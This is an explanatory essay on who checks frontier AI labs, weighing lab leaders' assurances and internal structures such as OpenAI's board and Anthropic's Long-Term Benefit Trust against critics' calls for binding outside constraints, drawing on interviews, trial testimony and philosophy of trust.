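# Trusting well-intentioned leaders or binding them: the debate over who checks AI labs

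## What lab leaders promise and what their critics ask for

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Their leaders decide how fast to build, when a model is safe enough to release and who may use it, and some of them say openly that the technology could end in catastrophe. The debate over who checks the labs is about what happens if a leader gets such a decision badly wrong, or stops caring whether it is right. Lab leaders mostly respond with assurances, which are public statements that the company will act well or that someone can stop it if it does not. Their critics want structural checks, which are arrangements that give someone else the power to block, correct or remove the leader. The two positions overlap, because leaders often assure the public that a structural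 check already exists.

### Two answers to one interviewer

On 22 June 2023, Emily Chang of Bloomberg interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on stage at a technology summit in San Francisco. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Sam Altman Already Knew He was Going to Get Fired*, she told him that he held an incredible amount of power and asked, "Why should we trust you?" "You shouldn't," Altman replied. Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*, a collection of his remarks from that day, gives a fuller version of his answer. "No one person should be trusted here," he said. He pointed out that he had no super-voting shares, which let some founders outvote everyone else, and added, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He thought that governance of the technology belonged to humanity as a whole, and that the board should become more democratic over time until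 it included everyone.

Altman said people should not simply trust him and pointed instead to the board's power to fire him. The board did fire him in November 2023, but he was back within days. The question of whether to trust him has persisted. When The New Yorker raised it in an April 2026 headline, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI #16* that Altman's new reply was better rehearsed but still amounted to a no.

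Three years after the summit, Chang interviewed Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which he and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. In the conversation, which Bloomberg published in June 2026, she asked him why the government would let a private company control something so powerful instead of taking it over. Amodei called this a serious question. He did not want the government to take Anthropic over outright, and said he was scared of companies having the technology and of governments having it. According to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*, he then pointed to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management that can appoint and remove a majority of the company's directors and, through them, remove him.

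Chang also asked Amodei the question she had asked Altman, but about twelve minutes later, judging by the chapter times in Video Highlight's *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*. This time he talked about conduct. In the transcript of the shorter film, Bloomberg Originals' *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, he calls it "pretty rational" for someone who knows nothing about him or Anthropic to start from distrust, and says the company has to earn trust by what it does. According to The Indie Feed's *The Exponential Frontier* (2026), which summarises the longer cut, he mentioned delayed products and abandoned markets and asked people to judge Anthropic on its whole history.

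Altman pointed to a governance structure to explain why nobody needed to trust him, while Amodei did so to explain why a state need not seize his company. Both were responding to the worry that too few people hold too much power, and both described who could take that power away from them.

Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that Altman was talking about, and was one of the four directors who voted to fire him. In November 2026, the day after the US midterm elections, she recorded an episode of The Verge's podcast Decoder, where the host, Nilay Patel, raised the question of whether Altman is trustworthy. According to Infobae's Spanish account of the episode, she said that if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy, we are in pretty bad shape. She argued for different structures and for involving more people with more points of view. She also said that she would of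 course vote to fire him again, and that the directors had known it would be painful.

Toner's answer is nearly identical to the one Altman gave in 2023, but they draw different conclusions from it. Altman pointed to OpenAI's board as the reason his own trustworthiness did not matter much. Toner, having sat on that board, wants something else.

### Who can remove whom

A board of directors is a small group with final legal authority over a company. It appoints the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day, and can dismiss that person. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, so a founder who holds enough super-voting shares picks the people who are supposed to supervise him.

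In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, an organisation with a public purpose and no owners, which controlled the business that sold the products. Altman sat on the nonprofit's board but held no shares in OpenAI. *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (Robison, 2023) reports that he had originally declined shares so that a majority of the directors would stay independent of the company. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen call this pairing of nonprofit and for-profit a "tandem" structure, and OpenAI gave safety as its reason for using it.

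Anthropic chose to be a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance a stated public purpose against the interests of shareholders. In STVP's *Corporate Structure for Ethical AI* (2024), a speaker from Anthropic told a Stanford audience that the company wanted to have investors and issue shares like any other, while getting some legal protection from shareholder lawsuits. If it decided that a future model, "Claude 7" in the speaker's example, was less safe than it wanted, it could hold the model back at less legal risk than a conventional corporation would face. The speaker added that the protection was not perfect. It is also designed for directors who already want to be careful. The law gives directors considerable discretion in striking the balance, and those who cared mostly about revenue could use that discretion too.

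Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to influence who those directors are. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and can select and remove a share of the board that was to grow to a majority. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised Anthropic on the arrangement, presents it as a novel way to use corporate governance to keep AI development safe. To remove Amodei this way, the trustees would use a special class of shares to replace directors, and the new directors would then vote to dismiss him.

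That majority was very new when he described it. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes an Anthropic announcement of 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. Chang apparently recorded her interview on 30 April, the date given in a photo caption in Egypt Independent. Kingston himself answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the trust elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised.

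A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. If the policy is specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company followed it, it contains commitments as well as assurances. Even then, the company writes the policy itself and usually runs the tests.

### The case for relying on the leaders and their structures

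Altman and Amodei have a better case than their critics sometimes allow, and neither asked for blind faith. Their case begins with the claim that somebody will build this technology anyway. Amodei puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 per cent. In the Bloomberg film he traces that risk to the technology itself in a world of many countries and companies, where new companies appear if existing ones leave a gap. On this view, a careful company that quits does not lower the risk by much. One that stays can be like an airline ten times safer than its rivals, which still cannot promise that none of its planes will ever crash. Chang replied that nobody would board a plane with a 25 per cent chance of crashing. That is a fair reply for passengers who have a choice, but Amodei's point is that everyone is already exposed to the risk, whichever companies build the technology.

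In the transcript *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei says that the people building AI vary widely in how trustworthy they are, and that the trustworthy ones should get together and leave the others little choice but to adopt the same standards. He says commercial success helps them do this. Anthropic can be more careful now that it is in the lead, he argues, and a company further behind would have found it very hard to withhold Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, from general release.

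Amodei's last claim implies that a lab with a comfortable lead has money to spare for caution. The critics believe roughly the reverse. In their view, such a lab has more revenue, investment, employee shares and market position to lose every year by keeping an expensive promise, and more people around the chief executive would lose with him. What labs did as they grew should give some evidence of which effect is stronger.

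The leaders also discuss their motives. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and Amodei argues that this spares it the incentive to make addictive products that comes with advertising. Altman told the 2023 summit that he already had enough money, and acknowledged that he got other things out of the job, such as impact and a place in interesting conversations. Robison quotes Altman's mentor Paul Graham, who said Altman would work on something that would not make him richer because he probably had enough money and because he likes power. Owning no shares removes a real financial temptation, but it does not address the attraction of power, which matters more when the worry is about power.

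Amodei has recently begun appealing to results as well. In August 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that AI companies face "a crisis of trust" that no advertising campaign will fix. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he said, and he accepted that the industry, Anthropic included, had not yet delivered on its big promises. A cure would change how people feel about AI companies. It would be good evidence that Anthropic is competent and that its products do good, but much weaker evidence about what the company does when a safety promise gets in the way of a launch.

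Finally, timing seems to me the best part of the case. Amodei says that earlier powerful technologies began with governments, whereas private companies built AI and government is arriving late. He calls this dangerous and unstable and says he would not have chosen it. If outside rules are missing, a check that a company builds for itself is better than none. The leaders have also asked for outside checks. In 2023, Altman wanted certification, external audits and safety tests for models above some capability threshold. In 2026, Amodei wanted the law to require testing and auditing before release, and "checks and balances everywhere".

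### What the critics want instead

Toner's argument does not need Altman to be a bad man. It would apply just as well to someone whose intentions were excellent, since the public has no good way to confirm that they are, and no say in who holds the job next. (She and Tasha McCauley, another of the directors who fired Altman, had criticised OpenAI publicly in a 2024 article, which The Decoder covered.)

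Amodei's own history supports the critics' case. He told Chang that he left OpenAI because he had come to feel that he could not trust people there and that their values were not what they claimed. Disagreements over safety, he said, would not have been enough to make him leave. He had worked there for about four years. If it can take a senior insider that long to decide whom to trust, a voter or a customer has little hope of doing it from interviews. Amodei concludes that the trustworthy companies should set the pace, but a critic can conclude from the same facts that nobody's safety should depend on guessing correctly which companies those are.

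Critics ask for binding constraints, meaning ones that the person constrained cannot lift alone and that somebody else can enforce without excessive burden. Most safety frameworks look weak by that standard. Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, complained in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI in the AM* (2026) that voluntary commitments give companies a reason to grade their own homework, and joked that internal evaluations never find a model to be high-risk. The joke overstates the problem, because Anthropic held Mythos back over dangers it had itself reported. But one company's restraint with one model does not remove the incentive Gleave describes.

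Gleave would start modestly, with standard terms for how many weeks outside testers get and what access they have. He also favours a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices stockbrokers in the United States. Most of the proposed body's board would be independent of the industry, and the body could withdraw a company's certification. Amodei publicly supported a FINRA-like body on 15 August 2026. The labs and their critics therefore partly agree, since two of the most prominent lab leaders say they want an outside institution with real powers. Until one exists, the public has to rely on the labs' internal structures.

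Much of the debate is about whether those structures work. The essay *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not published the details of the trust, that stockholders could apparently overrule or change it, and that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. These objections don't accuse Amodei of bad faith, since he could believe what he told Chang and be mistaken about how much the trust could do.

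Formal power, what the documents allow a body to do, differs from effective power, what it can do in practice once others react. A chief executive's statement that "the board can fire me" is reassuring only if the directors have the legal right to do it and nobody they might upset can take that right away first. The directors must also find out that something is wrong, often from information the chief executive controls, and be willing to act on it. The dismissal must then survive the response of investors, employees and business partners. The company's charter establishes little beyond the legal right.

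Even if a board fires the chief executive and the dismissal stands, it may come too late, after the company has released the model. The successor would also face the same investors and competitors. Many critics therefore want someone outside the company to be able to stop a particular decision before it takes effect, even if the board can reliably fire the chief executive.

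## What trust in a leader means and what could justify it

When Emily Chang asked Altman and Amodei why anyone should trust them, neither had to explain what trusting them would mean. What trust means affects what would count as a good reason for it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

To trust someone, the philosopher Annette Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), is to rely on their good will, which gives them a chance to do harm. She distinguishes this from relying on someone's habits, as Immanuel Kant's neighbours did when they told the time by his routine. If Kant had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they were not relying on his good will. Trust also tends to give the trusted person discretion. Parents who leave a child with a babysitter can't list everything that might come up during the evening, so they let the babysitter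 decide.

Some of the reasons lab leaders give for trusting them are only reasons for relying on them. Amodei says that selling to businesses spares Anthropic the incentive to make addictive products, but this would be just as true under a chief executive who cared nothing for the public. People need to trust him in Baier's sense when incentives no longer push him to act well, such as when a worrying test result that only a few employees know about would delay a profitable launch.

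The political scientist Russell Hardin gave a less warm account in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), which treats trust as a belief about another person's interests. I trust you in some matter if I think your interests include mine, usually because you want our relationship to continue. Hardin called this "encapsulated interest". On his account, trust always involves a person who trusts, a person who is trusted and the matter it concerns, so it makes little sense to ask whether someone is trusted in general. Because trust is a belief, it can be mistaken, and nobody can simply decide to have it.

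Hardin's account is a problem for the labs because it implies that the people with the best grounds for trusting a lab leader are those who already have some power over him. Investors, senior staff and large customers have continuing relationships with a chief executive and can leave, so he has reason to take their interests as partly his own. Someone who has never used a chatbot has no such relationship with him, yet would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone. Hardin doubted that ordinary citizens could know enough about government officials to trust them in his sense, and they know even less about what happens inside a private company.

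Onora O'Neill, a philosopher who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, separates trust, which is an attitude towards another person, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that person. The two often fail to match, as when someone trusts a con artist. O'Neill therefore thinks we should aim to trust only the trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to aim for more trust in general. If she is right, low public trust in AI companies is a problem only to the extent that the companies deserve more.

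### Good will, honesty and competence

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, names ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make someone trustworthy. For lab leaders, competence, good will and honesty are clearer terms, and a leader can have any two of these qualities without the third.

A founder can be honest and competent but lack good will. He might say openly that he wants to own the most valuable company in history and will accept a good deal of risk to other people to get there, and then act accordingly. Outsiders could believe his safety reports, but they would be foolish to let him decide which models are safe enough to release.

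Suppose a chief executive means well and knows her field but isn't honest. She correctly believes that a new model is safe, but she tells her directors that the outside testers have finished when they haven't, because a delay would let a careless rival take the market. Nobody gets hurt this time, but she may be wrong about the next model, and her directors would have no way to catch the mistake.

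The directors who fired Altman may be an example of good will and honesty without competence, if we take them at their word about their reasons. Even if they were right about Altman, they may not have been competent to remove him. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist at the time, testified under oath on 1 October 2025. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says that the directors rushed the process because they were inexperienced in board matters. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer whom they made interim chief executive, testified that their handling of the dismissal caused "complete and utter chaos", according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*.

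Dishonesty in a leader is especially damaging because directors and regulators have to judge the leader's good will and competence largely from information the leader provides. If they can't believe that information, they can't judge those two qualities either. This is why so much of the argument about Altman has been about whether he tells the truth, even though most people worry more about whether he will release something dangerous.

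### The case for leaving decisions to a leader

One argument for trusting leaders is that nobody can write rules in advance for every decision a lab will face. Labs regularly find that a model can do something no earlier model could, and someone has to decide that week what to do about it. Anthropic faced such a decision when it found how well Mythos could hack. A rule strict enough to cover every such surprise would stop a lot of harmless work, while a looser rule would still leave the decision to someone's judgement.

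If somebody has to use judgement, there is a decent case for the founder. Founders who care about safety have usually thought about it for years, and they see test results, staff disagreements and commercial pressures that outsiders hear about late or never. OpenAI's lawyer pressed this point when she questioned Sutskever in a deposition about the directors Toner and McCauley. He recalled that neither always came to board meetings in person. He said they seemed to have some familiarity with OpenAI's operations, but he found it hard to assess how much.

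But a leader can cause the ignorance that makes outsiders look unqualified. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board voiced "extreme concern" about the company releasing ChatGPT without any real communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies, has four children with him, and was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI. If her account is right, management was partly responsible for the directors' distance from the decision. That would be a reason to give directors more information rather than to give management more freedom.

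Defenders of leaders can also point out that any oversight body is made up of people. Whoever oversees a founder might be foolish, vain or corrupt, and would need overseeing too. Sutskever has come to a gloomy version of this view. He testified that, with very few exceptions, the person in charge of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) will probably be someone very good at handling power. He compared it to choosing between politicians and thought a saint would find it very hard to get the job.

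Trust can't be eliminated, but some arrangements require much less of it than others. An overseer who can only block a release needs to be trusted less than a founder who can release anything. With that overseer in place, a reckless release happens only if the founder makes a mistake and the overseer misses it, which is less likely than the founder's mistake alone unless the same pressures act on both.

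Another problem is who takes over when the trusted person leaves. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, Altman described a "hair-raising" conversation from OpenAI's early years, when Musk wanted control of the organisation and the other founders asked him who would have it after his death. Altman testified that Musk thought control should perhaps pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). This is one rival's account of another, but the founders' question was a good one, because even someone with excellent reasons to trust a founder has no reason yet to trust the founder's heirs. Altman told the court that he and the others had started OpenAI partly to keep AGI out of any single person's hands, "no matter how good their intents are".

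### Stewards and agents

Management scholars have had a similar argument about ordinary companies. Agency theory, which Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), assumes that owners (the principals) hire a manager (the agent) who has his own aims and knows more about the business than they do. The owners can monitor the manager and tie his income to theirs, but both measures cost money, and he will still do some things that serve his interests better than theirs. The theory gives a reason for most corporate governance practices, including independent directors, audits and share options.

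Davis, Schoorman and Lex Donaldson proposed an alternative in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). They argued that some managers are stewards, who get more satisfaction from serving the organisation's goals than from serving themselves. A steward typically identifies closely with the organisation and works more for achievement and purpose than for pay. Stewards do best with wide discretion. Monitoring a steward closely wastes money and can do harm, since a committed manager takes it as a sign that the owners expect him to cheat.

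The paper treats the relationship as a choice each side makes, and does not claim that all managers are stewards. If the owners give discretion and the manager acts as a steward, the company has the best chance of performing well. If the owners impose controls and the manager acts as a self-interested agent, the controls limit losses. Trouble comes when the two sides choose differently. A steward under tight controls becomes frustrated and may start to behave like an agent, and a self-interested manager with wide discretion takes advantage of the owners.

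For frontier labs, these two mistakes differ greatly in how much harm they can do. Controlling a real steward too tightly slows the lab somewhat, lowers morale and may drive out a good chief executive. Giving full discretion to someone who only looks like a steward could, on the lab leaders' own estimates of the danger, do far more harm, mostly to people outside the company. An owner who cannot tell which kind of manager he has may reasonably gamble on trusting him when only his own money is at stake, but that gamble is much harder to defend when it puts people at risk who never agreed to it.

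Stewardship theory also leaves open what the steward looks after. In the 1997 paper, it is the organisation. A lab leader could be a devoted steward of his company and still endanger the public if the company's survival conflicted with public safety. OpenAI's directors and executives disagreed about such a conflict in November 2023. According to Sutskever's testimony, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever said that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that at that moment his answer was definitely no.

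### What outsiders can learn from words and acts

Even if trusting the right leader would be a good idea, an outsider still has to work out which leaders are the right ones. A simple probability example helps show which evidence is worth having. The example below uses invented numbers and simplifies trustworthiness to something a leader either has or lacks.

Say that a member of the public starts out thinking that there is a 0.6 probability that a certain chief executive is trustworthy. The chief executive then gives an interview and assures everyone that safety comes first. A trustworthy leader would almost certainly say this, with probability 0.95, but so would an untrustworthy one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

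(0.6 × 0.95) / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.57 / 0.95 = 0.6

The listener has learned nothing about whether the leader is trustworthy, because trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders would make this statement equally readily. Economists call such a statement cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by making it. How moving the interview was matters only if trustworthy people are better at moving an audience.

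Now suppose that the company gives up a lot of revenue for the sake of safety. This is expensive, so even trustworthy leaders do it only half the time, with probability 0.5. Untrustworthy leaders do it with probability 0.2, perhaps because they expect good publicity. The calculation becomes:

(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.30 / 0.38 ≈ 0.79

The sacrifice is good evidence of trustworthiness because trustworthy leaders are two and a half times as likely to make it as untrustworthy ones. The size of the sacrifice matters only if it changes that ratio. If customers and staff come to reward visible caution, and untrustworthy leaders begin to imitate the sacrifice with probability 0.4, it raises the estimated probability that a leader is trustworthy to only 0.65.

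Inaction is also evidence. If the leader had the same opportunity and kept the revenue, the estimate would fall from 0.6 to about 0.48. Outsiders often miss this evidence because a company can announce that it gave something up, but has nothing to announce when it decides to carry on as before, and may be the only one that knows there was a decision.

Altman's cross-examination in May 2026 produced several examples of cheap talk. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, began by asking Altman whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman paused and said "I think so", according to The Mendocino Voice. Asked whether he was honest, Altman said he believed so, then changed his answer to yes when Molo challenged the word "believed", as Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* recounts. Altman was under oath, which normally makes a false statement risky, but convicting someone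 of perjury for having too high an opinion of his own character would be close to impossible. The oath therefore adds very little credibility to answers like these. It adds much more when a witness describes a particular conversation that other people can confirm or deny.

### The evidence on Altman's honesty

Outsiders know more about Altman than about any other lab leader, mainly because of that trial and a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. The quality of this evidence varies widely. Some is sworn testimony from witnesses who could be prosecuted for lying. Some comes from documents, which stay the same when people later fall out but show only what their writers believed or wanted others to believe. The rest consists of allegations that no court has tested, often made by people with a grievance.

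The most serious sworn claim comes from Murati, who now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. The court played her video deposition on 6 May 2026. According to The Verge's report, relayed in *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the internal board that reviews models for safety before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, Murati answered "no". If she is right, Altman lied to a senior executive about a safety procedure, and lies like that would make a leader's assurances worthless.

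A document from 2023 seems to back her up. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors, and on its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". One section concerns what appears to be the same episode. Its heading describes a lie to Murati about what Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, thought about the safety board. But Sutskever conceded in his deposition that every screenshot in that section came from Murati. He never spoke to Kwon about it. He did not know whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review after all, or whether Altman had wanted it to. He said he had thought at the time that he knew, and has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

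So the memo and the testimony both come from one witness to this episode, Murati, and should count as one accusation. Suppose that a trustworthy leader has a 0.2 chance of attracting a credible accusation of lying and an untrustworthy one a 0.6 chance. Starting again from a 0.6 probability that the leader is trustworthy, one accusation lowers the estimate to 0.33, and two independent accusations lower it to 0.14. If the second accusation repeats the first, the estimate stays at 0.33. The memo does show that Murati was giving her account in 2023, well before she had a company of her own to promote, but not that the account is correct.

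Other parts of the memo have the same weakness. Sutskever wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was reporting a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap, and he did not check it with Lightcap. Tech Brew notes that Altman denies Y Combinator fired him. Sutskever may still have been sincere. He told the lawyers that he had thought Altman should go, and that he kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear.

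Murati's wider testimony is hard for either side to use. She said that Altman was "not always" honest with her, undermined her and set executives against one another. She also said that her issues with him were "very much around management", as Financial Express reports, and that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive. Her September 2022 memo to Altman is consistent with this. In the lines that Reuters quotes, in a report carried by The Standard, she complains of panic, chaos and a habit of trying to do everything fast, but does not mention lying. Because she wanted Altman back in his job, she had little reason in 2023 to exaggerate his faults, but she evidently also thought that they mattered less than keeping the company together.

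Toner also gave evidence of a pattern. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she testified by video that the directors had no single cause for firing Altman and were responding to behaviour related to "his honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. She had made a stronger claim in 2024, though not under oath. Fortune (2024) quotes her as claiming that all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". She also alleged that Altman lied to other directors to push her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that was more favourable to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it, because he thought the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He did not confirm that Altman lied to other directors about it.

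The New Yorker's reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, collected far more allegations than any court heard. They spoke to over a hundred people and obtained internal papers, including seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*. (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that these pages also covered OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, which is probably why they are longer than the 52-page memo.) The reporters also quote private notes by Amodei, who wrote, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself." The notes are evidence only of Amodei's opinion, and he went on to found OpenAI's main rival.

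In an interview about the investigation, WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, both reporters say they found no smoking gun. They describe an accumulation of episodes, from a boast about table tennis that Altman says was probably a joke to alleged deception of directors and executives about safety testing. Marantz says that Altman publicly sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models while privately negotiating for the same contract. This is one of the better examples, and it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a private meeting in 2023.

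Farrow sees Altman as a man who dislikes conflict, tells people what they want to hear and often believes it as he says it, rather than as a villain. If Farrow is right, outsiders will find it harder to judge whether to trust Altman, because looking for signs of insincerity won't help when he believes what he is saying. The reporters also spent months investigating lurid claims about Altman's private life that people in the industry repeated to them as common knowledge. They found no evidence for the claims, and found that rivals were spreading them. This is a reason to be cautious about concluding that Altman is a liar because so many people call him one, since many of them may have heard the same story.

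Witnesses also vouched for Altman's honesty. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had been honest with him in all their direct dealings. Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent the board a note listing them before it updated its policy. The Standard reports both, along with Altman's testimony that he generally recused himself where a conflict might arise and did not believe he misled people in business. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists his stakes in the payments company Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. All three have had dealings with OpenAI, so Altman had a financial interest in its decisions even though he held no OpenAI shares.

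This testimony deserves weight, but it doesn't contradict Murati's. Her main complaint, as Khaleej Times quotes it, was that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Someone who does that will have been honest with some colleagues, and Achiam may well be one of them. Taylor joined the board only after Altman's return in late 2023, so he can't say what earlier directors heard. Both men also hold positions at a company that depends heavily on Altman's reputation, much as several witnesses on the other side compete with him or have fallen out with him. The jury didn't have to decide which side's witnesses to believe, because it rejected Musk's claims for being filed too late.

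The evidence as a whole makes it likely that by the autumn of 2023 several of the people who worked most closely with Altman could no longer rely on what he told them. Sutskever, Murati and Toner all swore to some version of this, and although they shared information, each also had years of direct dealings with him. The evidence for any particular lie is weaker, including the one about the safety review, which rests on Murati's word and on what Kwon would say. Very little of the evidence as a whole bears on whether Altman means well or is good at running a company.

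How much this should worry someone depends on what they need Altman to do, which is Hardin's third part. Murati could think him less than honest and still want him back, because in November 2023 she needed somebody who could stop OpenAI from falling apart. The public needs him to report accurately on dangers it can't see for itself, and honesty matters most for that.

It also took the public a long time to learn any of this. The directors said in November 2023 that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, but outsiders first heard the main witnesses under oath two and a half years later, and only because a hostile billionaire sued. Amodei and Hassabis have not been through a similar trial. They may well be more honest than Altman, but the lack of a public memo about either of them like OpenAI's 52-page one is weak evidence of that, because OpenAI's memo would probably have stayed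 secret if the directors had never acted on it.

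## Why good intentions may not be enough

Even the sworn testimony about Altman reveals little about whether he means well. Critics of the labs have an argument that works whatever the answer is, and it has four premises:

1. Outsiders cannot observe a leader's intentions.
2. Intentions change, and leaders leave.
3. Competition punishes a company that keeps a costly promise alone.
4. People who live under someone's unchecked power suffer a wrong, even if that person uses it kindly.

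The critics conclude that the public needs constraints that someone other than the leader can enforce. Premises 1 to 3 each give some reason to expect trouble from relying on a leader's word. Premise 4 is a moral claim that could be true even if nothing ever went wrong.

### Premise 1: outsiders cannot observe intentions

Constitution writers faced this problem long before AI. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a system of government should assume every man is a knave who cares only about his private interest. Without that assumption, he warned, citizens have only the good will of their rulers to protect them, which is "no security at all".

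David Hume argued that governments should be designed as if everyone were a knave, though he did not think that most people are. He found it strange that a maxim could be "true in politics, which is false in fact", and explained it by how people behave in groups. Concern for their honour restrains individuals, but a man who acts with a party can count on its approval for whatever helps the party, and he soon learns to despise what opponents say about him. An assembly also decides by majority, so if self-interest moves most of its members, the whole body acts as if none of them cared about the public. Hume's maxim is therefore a rule for designing institutions that can withstand knaves, even if most people are not knaves.

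In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies hold a lot of non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories did not think all the companies would share it voluntarily, because the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They also did not believe that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were enough to change this.

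Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories explained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to support a culture of open criticism and to set up an anonymous channel to directors, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. This proposal is odd given the problem they described, because it consists entirely of promises by the companies. They offered it for as long as governments had no effective oversight.

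Even a board member may find it hard to raise doubts about a leader. According to Zvi's summary of the New Yorker investigation, Sutskever was so afraid of Altman that he sent his evidence as disappearing messages.

Still, the premise is too strong. People judge one another's intentions all the time and mostly get by. The Freeman's *Is Every Man a Knave?* points out that Hume himself often observed people putting what is right ahead of what is convenient. Outsiders can also learn something from the sacrifices a leader makes. In the invented example used earlier, one large sacrifice raised the probability that a leader is trustworthy from 0.6 to about 0.79. But that leaves roughly one chance in five that she isn't, which is a lot of doubt about someone who has the final say on releasing a dangerous model. The premise holds in a weaker form: outsiders can't learn a leader's intentions accurately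 enough, or soon enough, to rely on them when a mistake could be catastrophic.

Aronoff (2026), in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, thinks the public should stop debating whether AI chief executives are good people. She was writing in The New Republic on 6 October, days after Altman told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. She argues that chief executives have a financial interest in how people answer moral questions about their products, and that they also benefit when the public debates their character instead of how to regulate their companies. In her view, their character doesn't matter, and only laws will protect everyone else.

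But talk about character can also lead people to ask for oversight. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus (2026) recommended the New Yorker investigation to his readers. He then asked whether they would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. For Marcus, a long-standing critic of OpenAI, Altman's record is a reason to have outsiders review his decisions. Aronoff doesn't show that interest in Altman's character has displaced any particular law. She also overstates her case when she says that such companies have no legal obligation to the public good, since Anthropic's directors must by law weigh a public purpose.

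Her approach does have one advantage over his, which is that it would still apply if somebody more honest took Altman's job.

### Premise 2: intentions change, and leaders leave

In 2019 Altman warned that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was too dangerous to release in full. A few years later he gave everyone free access to models many times more capable. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* pairs this history with his defence of himself in the New Yorker. He said some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what he thinks and sticks with it, but he works in a field that changes extremely quickly.

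This is a good defence, because people can keep the same intentions and act differently when the facts change. Few people today would call GPT-2 dangerous, and a leader who still treated it as a threat would show bad judgement.

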